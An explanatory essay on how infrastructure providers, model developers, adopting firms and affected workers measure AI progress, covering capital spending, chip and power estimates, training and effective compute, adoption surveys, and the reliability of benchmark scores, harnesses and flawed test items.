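# How different actors measure AI progress, and whether their indicators can be reconciled

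## What is being measured, and who measures it?

Measuring progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means tracking the resources that go into AI systems, what the systems can do, how many people and firms use them, and what happens as a result. No agreed unit covers all of these. Companies that build data centres count dollars and megawatts, companies that train models report test scores, and firms that use AI look at uptake and time saved. Everyone else mostly notices effects on jobs and decisions, and things going wrong.

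Four figures from 2026, one for each of these groups, illustrate how much the resulting pictures of AI progress differ. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what four of the largest technology companies have told investors they will spend on buildings and equipment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI models, uses each model's results on many tests to estimate a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, reproduces the US Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of businesses. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to compare young workers in AI-exposed occupations, those whose tasks AI could most readily take over, with young workers in other occupations.

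| Whose view | Indicator | Figure and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure providers | Capital spending planned for 2026 by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion (30 October 2026) | Fitzgerald |
| Model developers | Yearly rise of the best ECI score since September 2024 | 14 points (early September 2026) | Epoch AI |
| Organisations that use AI | US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% (two weeks to 1 November 2026) | Kent Applied, from Census data |
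| People affected by AI | Employment of 22–25-year-olds in exposed jobs, against where it would be had it kept pace with their less-exposed peers | 19% lower (June 2026) | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |

Someone who saw only the first row would probably conclude that AI was growing very fast, especially after learning that the same four companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The second row suggests steadier progress, with the best score rising in a straight line for about two years. The third row shows that roughly three quarters of American firms still don't report using AI, four years after the release of ChatGPT. The fourth row may suggest to a 23-year-old looking for a first programming job that AI has already changed the job market, but experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

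The rows also contain different kinds of numbers. The first is a plan, the second a slope, the third a share, and the last a shortfall against a hypothetical case. Averaging them would be meaningless, and it isn't obvious that they should move together.

### The actors, and those who measure for them

An *infrastructure provider* supplies the chips, data centres, cloud services or power on which AI runs. A *model developer* is a company or institute that trains AI models. A *deploying organisation* is a firm or public body that uses AI in its own work or the services it offers. *Affected people* are those AI acts on, whether or not they use it, such as workers, patients, job applicants, residents near data centres and victims of misuse.

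*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides the AI supply chain into six roles, which include data providers and the intermediaries that label data or adapt models for others. Neither of those two groups publishes a figure that people commonly quote as a sign of AI progress, so using four groups instead of six loses little. "Affected people" is wider than the paper's category of users and consumers because it includes people who may never use an AI product, such as those living beside a data centre.

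As Hopkins and colleagues point out, one actor can hold several roles. Microsoft, for example, rents out computing power through its Azure cloud, trains its own Phi models, and sells AI inside its Office software. Its staff are also affected by AI. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, the company offered voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 of them to save money. "How AI is going at Microsoft" could therefore refer to its cloud business, its models, its software sales or its staff, and AI may be going well for some of these and badly for others in the same year.

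Outsiders do much of the measuring. *Independent evaluators* test models or compile data on them without belonging to a developer. They include Epoch AI, METR (a non-profit that studies what AI models can do on their own) and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Statistical offices survey firms and households. Hopkins and colleagues' map places regulators outside the supply chain, as bodies that may study it or intervene in it. Some measurements use data collected for other purposes, such as the payroll records behind the table's last row, which exist because ADP, a payroll company, pays people on behalf of their employers. People affected by AI rarely seem to produce the numbers about themselves, although the 272 experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to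 AI's risks.

Outsiders also face constraints. Willison (2026) notes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order required the Bureau to replace the term "AI". Since 19 October 2026, it has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The 25.0% in the table comes from the new wording. The last result under the old wording was 24.6%, and the first under the new one was 24.2%. Results sometimes changed by more than this between earlier fortnights, when the wording stayed the same, so the new term has had no visible effect yet, though two surveys are very little evidence.

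### From chips to harms

The indicators measure different stages of a chain. Developers use chips, power and money to build models with some level of capability, and people and firms then use those models. That use changes outcomes such as output, pay and hiring, and some of those outcomes are harms. Capital spending is an input, the ECI measures capability, and the Census Bureau's share of firms measures use. A deploying organisation that measures its productivity is measuring an outcome. The employment gap is also an outcome and, if AI caused it, a harm to the people who weren't hired.

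Each step takes time. Microsoft recently cut its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because "third party capacity deliveries" were delayed, Fitzgerald reports. The wait between use and outcomes looks much longer. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Over roughly the same period, the best ECI score rose from 126 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 153 (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025), according to Epoch AI.

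This may be a lag, since the executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week and expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. It may also mean that the effect is small and will stay small. A survey at a single date can't distinguish between these readings, so people who cite the lag as established are assuming it exists. Repeating the survey with the same kind of firm in two or three years would settle the question.

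Later links in the chain also depend on more causes. A model's test score depends on the model and on how the tester set up the test. Whether a firm uses that model also depends on its price, the firm's staff and probably its lawyers' advice. Whether the firm then hires a 23-year-old depends on interest rates, remote work and the supply of graduates as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked several such rival explanations and still do not claim that AI caused the gap they found. The numbers that are quick to collect and easy to interpret come from the start of the chain, but the outcomes most people care about are at the end.

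The chain is a simplification, since effects can skip links. Data centres use power and water whether or not anyone finds the resulting model useful. Microsoft's redundancy offer, if the reported motive is right, puts jobs at risk because AI is expensive, even though no model is doing the employees' work. Anyone counting "jobs lost to AI" would have to decide whether to include it. The chain also loops, because revenue from use pays for the next round of chips.

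### Some vocabulary of measurement

An *indicator* is a number that people take as a sign of something they can't observe directly. For example, the number of coats on the pegs in a school corridor indicates how many children are inside. This works well in winter but badly in summer, when few children wear coats. In AI, the standard indicator is a model's score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. People take the score as a sign of the model's capability.

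*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the thing it is said to measure. A multiple-choice driving theory test has reasonable construct validity for knowledge of the rules of the road and very little for the ability to park. "AI adoption" shows how much can hang on this. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, set three American surveys from the end of 2025 side by side and got four answers:

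- 18% of firms used AI.
- 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work.
- 54% of the labour force worked at firms that used large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.
- 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI of any sort.

All four go by the name of adoption, and Allen treats each survey as the best source for a different question.

Small changes in a question's wording can also change what it measures. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". That wording was meant to exclude simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Bureau then broadened the question to any business function. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February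 2026, on Willison's reading of the data. Large firms are unlikely to have changed that much in five months, so most of the increase surely comes from the new wording.

Indicators also differ in which comparisons their numbers allow. An *ordinal scale* only ranks, as the finishing order of a race does without showing whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. On an *interval scale*, equal steps stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Epoch AI presents the ECI as an interval scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the distance between two models is meaningful, as Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains. GPT-5's 20-point lead therefore doesn't mean that it is 15% more capable. Percentage comparisons are valid for dollars and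 headcounts, which have a real zero.

The choice of scale can decide whether progress appears to speed up, which explains some disputes about whether AI is accelerating. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs for it, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. On a linear scale, an increase from eight hours to sixteen is eight times as large as an increase from one to two, but on a logarithmic scale they are equal because both are doublings. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon when it compares trends, because this makes progress roughly linear. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals is a straight line on a logarithmic scale and an increasingly steep curve on a linear one.

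Finally, a *level* differs from a *rate of change*. A low level that rises quickly can overtake a higher one that rises slowly. The share of US firms using AI is low, but it rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 under the same question, according to Kent Applied's table. That rise can be reported as 7.3 percentage points or as 42%.

A rate of change also requires start and end figures calculated the same way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' headline figures were a 13% decline in 2025 and a 19% gap in 2026, but the two come from different calculations. The current calculation gives 15% for 2025, so the gap grew by four percentage points in a year, not six.

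### Three senses of "reconcile"

When people ask whether two indicators can be reconciled, they may want any of three things.

*Conversion* means that a rule turns one indicator into the other, as with Fahrenheit and Celsius. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper from 2026, gives 18% of firms using AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and 32% when each firm counts in proportion to its employees. The second figure answers the question "what share of employees work at a firm that uses AI?", and one gets to it by reweighting. The ingredients for October 2026 are available from Willison (use by size of firm, averaged over six surveys) and Allen (how firms and jobs are distributed across sizes):

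| Employees | Firms using AI | Share of all firms | Share of all employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | about 22.6% | 95% | 26.6% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

Multiplying the first column of percentages by the second and adding the products gives about 23% of firms. Multiplying it by the third instead gives about 34% of employment. Both results are approximate because the 22.6% is a simple average of four smaller size classes. The rule works, but it needs the breakdown by size, because the 34% can't be calculated from the 23% alone.

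The same exercise shows that converting from firms to workers does not reconcile the surveys. Allen suspects that differences in who the surveys sample and whether they count firms or workers explain most of the gap between 18% and 78%. But weighting the Census Bureau's own figure by employment raises it only to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. The rest must come from other differences, perhaps in which firms respond, who fills in the form, or what that person counts as using AI, and there is no formula to adjust for those.

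*Prediction* is a weaker requirement: one indicator has to forecast the other, but the two need not measure the same thing. A falling barometer predicts rain, though no one can convert air pressure into millimetres of rain. In the same working paper, firms' stated plans implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. In the three surveys from late June to late July 2026, the share was between 21.5% and 21.8%. The forecast was good, but it was also easy because it covered only half a year and stayed within one survey and one link of the chain. A forecast of employment based on capital spending would have to cover every link from inputs to outcomes.

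*Compatibility* is the weakest of the three. Two indicators are compatible if both can be true because they describe different things. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll sample, total employment grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment of 22–25-year-olds in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%. These figures don't contradict each other, but neither can be calculated from the other. Compatibility is easy to claim, so anyone who claims it should be able to name the difference in group, period or definition that allows both figures to be true. Sometimes there isn't one. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expect it to raise employment at theirs by 0.5%. If both samples represent the same firms, at least one group is wrong.

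## What do infrastructure providers count, and how well does it track capability?

Companies that supply the hardware for AI publish what they spend and sell. Outsiders combine those figures with satellite images and other evidence to estimate how much computing power exists, how much electricity it can draw, and how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) went into training a given model. These figures all measure inputs, so they are early signs of capability only if more input reliably yields better models. That has been roughly true over decades but is much less certain from one model to the next.

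### Money

Capital spending covers assets a company will use for years, such as buildings and servers. Listed companies report it every quarter, so it is the easiest of these indicators to obtain. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% of what they spent in all of 2024.

Other counts of the same quarter differ. Finance.ua cites a Financial Times total of $207 billion, up 83% from $113 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald includes finance leases (long rentals accounted for much like purchases), which probably explains most of the gap, since his figure for Amazon alone is about $3 billion higher. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle and reports $230.4 billion, up 118% from $105.8 billion. Its year-earlier total is lower than the Financial Times's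 even though it includes one more company, so the two counts must also use different definitions of spending. PYMNTS Intelligence counts only property and equipment, which may leave out leases. Depending on the definition, spending rose by about four fifths or more than doubled.

The money also buys things other than computing power. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion. Google put about 35% of its technical infrastructure spending into data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years, and the rest into servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six. Some of the growth in spending comes from higher prices. Amazon raised its 2026 plan by $20 billion mainly because memory chips had become more expensive, according to 许's *美股科技巨头财报季留下的悬念*, a Chinese-language report on the second-quarter results. Microsoft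 expected higher chip prices to add $25 billion to its bill. Together, these two increases equal about 6% of the four companies' planned spending for the year and buy little or no extra computing power.

Capital spending can also understate how much infrastructure is being built for a company. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will lease the facilities from 2028 and 2029. Most of that construction won't appear in Meta's capital spending while it is under way, and Fitzgerald isn't sure that even Meta's 20% share will.

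A more basic problem is that companies spend ahead of demand. Murugaboopathy (2026) calculated in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* that five of them (the four above and Oracle) spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That exceeded the cash their operations generated, for the first time in data going back to 2011. In a November survey that PYMNTS Intelligence cites, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre operators to announce a spending cut within six months, but none of the 180 technology executives whom PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed at large US companies planned to cut their AI budgets. Capital spending therefore measures how much demand a few boards expect, and they could overestimate or underestimate it. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so a cut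 this winter might not affect the supply of computing power until about 2028.

Chip revenue is a more direct measure of hardware. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, took $107.6 billion from data-centre customers in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The figure for the same quarter a year earlier was $51.2 billion (NVIDIA, 2025). Sales to the operators of the largest data centres rose by 71%, while sales to everyone else, including smaller AI clouds and industrial firms, rose by 195% to $47.5 billion. Counting only the four big spenders therefore leaves out the faster-growing part of the market. Nvidia's revenue includes that part, but not the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

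### Chips and megawatts

Adding up chips requires a common unit, because a new chip does far more work than an old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. A chip's value in H100e is the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second, divided by the H100's peak. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e. Chip counts alone can understate growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the mix had shifted to stronger models.

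Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips the main manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Manufacturers rarely disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI infers them from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. In most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

Delivered chips may also remain uninstalled for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025 and 16 million were in operation, assuming installation takes one quarter. A longer delay would lower the estimate of chips in operation.

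The H100e is also based on chips' specified peak performance, and real workloads often run below that peak because chips wait for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI now publishes a second index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that index, the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for 8-bit operations. If the new index is right, the usual count has understated the growth in what the hardware can do for users. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, uses measurements instead of specifications. It replays real coding sessions on a system and finds how many agents the system can serve at an acceptable speed per megawatt of measured power.

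Power is easier to observe from outside, since large sites need cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power available to a site's computers from this equipment or, when the type and number of chips are known, from what their servers draw. In November 2026 the three largest sites were:

- New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic use, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW)
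- SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 MW
- OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, at about 824 MW

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of these three could easily be wrong.

These figures measure capacity rather than electricity use, which depends on the computers' load, and nobody outside the companies knows that load. If New Carlisle's computers ran at full load all year, they would consume about 9 terawatt-hours, and cooling and other overheads would add perhaps a fifth.

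Megawatts also translate poorly into computing power. Epoch AI names Colossus 2 as the largest site by computing capacity, at 1.5 million H100e. New Carlisle has more power, but Epoch AI put its capacity at only about 700,000 H100e in July 2026. Such gaps usually arise because newer chips do more work per watt. NVIDIA claims that its Blackwell generation delivers ten times the throughput per megawatt of the previous one, though NVIDIA chose the benchmark. The improvement looks slower over a longer period. According to Epoch AI's summary of Pilz and colleagues' findings, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x a year and their power needs grew 2.0x, which implies that performance per watt improved by about a quarter each year. Epoch AI's figures show the record for computing capacity at one site doubling every seven months since August 2024, which is faster than the 2.5x annual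 growth that Pilz and colleagues found.

### What the hardware is doing

Counts of chips and megawatts don't distinguish between training the next model and answering questions with the current one. A data centre may do both, along with the experiments that precede a training run. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* states that Epoch AI's estimates for individual developers don't separate these uses. Most AI computing power is also outside the best-known developers. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined had under 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of the amount in operation. A doubling of the world's capacity could therefore lead to a much better model next year, or it could let the same models serve twice as many customers.

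Token counts capture some of the second possibility. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one, and cloud providers and developers count how many their models read and write. These totals show fairly well how busy the chips are, but they are a poor guide to how much people get done with them, because the number of tokens used per task keeps changing. Models that reason before they answer write out long intermediate steps. Agents may take 20 to 100 turns on a single task, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk. Suppose a chatbot answers a question in 500 tokens, while an agent takes 50 turns of 2,000 tokens each to do a task. The agent's task adds as much to the total as 200 chatbot answers. That task may be worth more than the 200 answers, or the agent may have spent 40 of its turns fixing its own mistakes.

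### Training compute

Training compute is the input most closely linked to a particular model. One can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed the chips achieve. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each can perform 10^15 operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the theoretical maximum is 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Well-run training typically achieves 35–50% of peak, which gives an estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, or 3.1 × 10^26 at 40%. If the developer keeps the number of chips and the running time secret, utilisation is a fairly small source of error compared with those two.

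In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier and trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. If that trend had continued, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, but there is no public evidence that any run did. People who quote the 5x rate for 2026, including those who use it to work out which models a legal threshold will cover, are therefore extrapolating from an older trend.

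With training compute added, the growth rates look like this:

| Input | Yearly growth | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | about 3.3x | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | 2.1x | year to October 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
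| Capital spending of four companies | 1.8x | year to third quarter 2026 | Fitzgerald |

These growth rates cover different periods, but their order makes sense. Computing power grows faster than spending because each dollar buys more operations over time. Training compute has grown faster still because developers use more chips in a single run and let it run for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Both sources of growth have limits, since a developer can't use more chips than it can get, and a run that lasts too long produces a model that is out of date when it finishes.

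### Effective compute

Developers also get more from each operation over time by improving their data, model designs and training methods. *Effective compute* is meant to account for this by multiplying physical compute by the gain in efficiency. If physical compute grows 5x in a year and efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x. The developer can then build a model that would have needed 15 times last year's physical compute with last year's methods.

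Published estimates of the efficiency gain range from about 3x to 60x a year, which makes an enormous difference:

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after one year | After two years | Share of growth from physical compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15x | 225x | 59% |
| 6x | 30x | 900x | 47% |
| 16x | 80x | 6,400x | 37% |
| 60x | 300x | 90,000x | 28% |

The last column uses logarithms because the two factors multiply. With a 3x efficiency gain, hardware contributes more than half of the growth and could reasonably be called the main driver, but with a 60x gain it contributes little more than a quarter. Hardware growth is fairly well known, at least up to 2025, so the uncertainty about its share comes almost entirely from efficiency, where estimates differ by a factor of twenty.

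The estimates differ partly because they measure different quantities. The 3x estimate is based on how well language models predict text, while Epoch AI's 6x estimate uses a capability score fitted to about 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI combined frontier models' scores with data on their training compute to calculate how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software. A method that improves coding or mathematics far more than text prediction would raise Epoch AI's estimate but barely affect the 3x estimate.

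The estimates of 16–60x measure how much less compute a later model needs to match a level that an earlier model reached. Catching up in this way is probably easier than advancing. For example, a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, which reduces the compute needed for an old capability without showing anyone how to reach a new one. So I'd be wary of reading 5 × 60 = 300 as growth at the frontier, because the 5 describes the largest models, while the 60 describes models that match last year's with less compute.

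Counts of training compute exclude the extra computing power that reasoning models use each time they answer. If a model scores higher because of this extra computation, a calculation like Epoch AI's may record the improvement as more efficient training, when the developer has moved some of the computation from training to use.

Using effective compute to predict capability is also partly circular. Epoch AI's 6x is the improvement in capability that remains after accounting for physical compute, so effective compute calculated this way will follow the past capability scores used to derive it. It predicts capability only if an efficiency gain estimated from earlier models correctly forecasts the scores of later ones.

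### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was clearly the better model, and on the scale behind Epoch AI's 6x estimate, its lead was as large as an average year of progress at the frontier. Yet Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute, so ranking the two by compute would probably put them in the wrong order.

This is good evidence that training compute alone can't rank individual models, even models from one developer released six months apart, but much weaker evidence that compute has stopped mattering. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-5's methods would have performed with as much training compute as GPT-4.5 had, and they might well have produced a better model than either. The comparison also leaves out the compute that OpenAI spent on experiments before the final run and the compute GPT-5 uses when it reasons.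 The finding is also an estimate, since OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for either model.

It does suggest that capability can improve without a larger training run. A forecaster who watched only for the next record-breaking run would not have anticipated GPT-5.

### Is compute still the main driver?

The best quantitative case that it is comes from Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. They borrow a standard formula from economics:

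Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is research output, K the stock of computing power, L the number of people in relevant occupations, and A everything else that affects productivity. The exponent α determines how much output responds to compute. In theory, each input's exponent equals its share of income if firms choose their inputs well and markets are competitive. Douglas and Verstyuk set α at 0.20 because research and development organisations pay their staff about 80% of the value they add.

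With α at 0.20, doubling computing power raises output by 15%, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74%. Compute can still be the main factor because it has grown much faster. It doubled about every two years, and the research workforce would have had to grow 9% a year to contribute as much. Five doublings of compute in a decade double output once, which is roughly how fast AI papers and patents have grown.

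The fit is worse for capability. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, and it doubled every two and a half to three years instead of every ten. They suggest that AI's share of all computing has risen, noting that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. That seems right, but it means the formula roughly matches benchmark progress only after its input is revised upwards. The index also has just 14 yearly observations, which many smooth curves would fit.

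I think a stronger objection is that 0.20 describes research organisations in general. A developer that spends more on chips than on salaries presumably has a higher α. If compute grows 5x and nothing else changes, output grows 1.4x with α at 0.2 and 2.2x with α at 0.5. The conclusion depends on α, which is the hardest of these numbers to observe, and effective compute has the same problem.

Recent evidence on whether growth in chip capacity drives capability is mixed. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Growth in new chip capacity had just slowed from 6x a year to 2.5x. If chips drove capability directly, the index's growth should have slowed too. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, in which a model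 practises tasks and receives rewards for success. But installing chips and training models takes time, so the 2023 surge in chip capacity could have contributed to the 2024 improvements. Developers may also have needed those chips to discover that the new methods worked. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* makes the more general point that compute matters for experiments as well as for large training runs.

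Epoch AI expects that training runs may stop getting longer, which could slow the growth of training compute after 2027 unless developers make up for it with more chips. A slowdown could provide a better test of whether compute is the main driver of capability. If capability kept growing at the same pace, the case for compute would look much weaker. Outsiders could run this test only if developers started publishing their training compute again.

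## What do model developers report, and what can a benchmark score support?

Test scores correctly rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, whereas training compute would probably have ranked it below. Developers usually announce a new model with a table of its benchmark scores, often beside those of its rivals. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, argue that these announcements now largely define the state of the art, as peer-reviewed papers used to.

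### What developers choose to show

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek recorded every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. The developers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and four Chinese companies. Together they highlighted 231 benchmarks, but 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

Developers described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai presented it as a test of reasoning, and xAI used it to show "cost-efficient intelligence".

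This freedom matters because a table can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Suppose two models are equally good and each beats the other on 15 of 30 benchmarks. Each developer can then publish a table of only its own model's 15 wins. Baack and colleagues couldn't see the scores that developers left out, so they can't show how often this happens.

The 63.2% figure also overstates how hard it is to compare models, because it counts benchmarks rather than announcements. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and 74.5% included at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge. Some of the models generate images, audio or video, and developers have little reason to give them the same tests as a coding model. Someone comparing two leading chatbots will probably find a few tests in common, though perhaps not the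 ones they care about.

Industry now supplies 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors and universities 39.0%. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares are 49.3% and 33.0%. Developers tested their own models on 36 benchmarks that they had at least partly written. None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias or safety, which developers usually cover in separate documents.

Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work more as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress than as standard measuring tools. Some of their best evidence concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after this report.

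The study covers only one year of announcements, so it can't show whether developers are as selective in their technical documentation. It is also only weak evidence that industry is taking over from academia. Academic benchmarks may take longer to catch on, in which case the newest benchmarks in any year's announcements would come from industry more often than the older ones.

### The software around the model

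A benchmark score also depends on the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the harness can affect a score. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. The score measures how efficiently a model plays by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number human testers took.

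On 3 September 2026, the foundation published two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Astra scored higher on the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

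OpenAI had already objected to the standard set-up in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the set-up discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the model could also no longer access its oldest moves. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

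Which harness is more useful depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's tools. A company that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's products should care more about the Provider Adapter results. A forecaster who compares developers needs Standard results, or Provider Adapter results for every model in the comparison.

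Comparing scores from the two different harnesses is misleading. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, features the 99.9%, and many reports compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra still has a very large lead over Sol, at 55 points, but about 40% of the reported 92-point gap came from the change of harness.

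### Faulty test items

A benchmark can also fail good answers to some of its questions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of each problem and writes a fix, which the benchmark checks with tests the model hasn't seen.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, most often tests that required details missing from the description. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

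OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for models, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, even an excellent programmer would score at most about 84%. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed a top score of 97.0% on 1 September 2026, by Claude Opus 5. With that score, the model failed only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones.

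Newer models may be good at guessing what the tests require, or the flaws may be less serious than OpenAI thought. The models may also have seen the answers, since the problems and their fixes are public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some problems. Epoch AI judged the benchmark's error rate relatively low in a review, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

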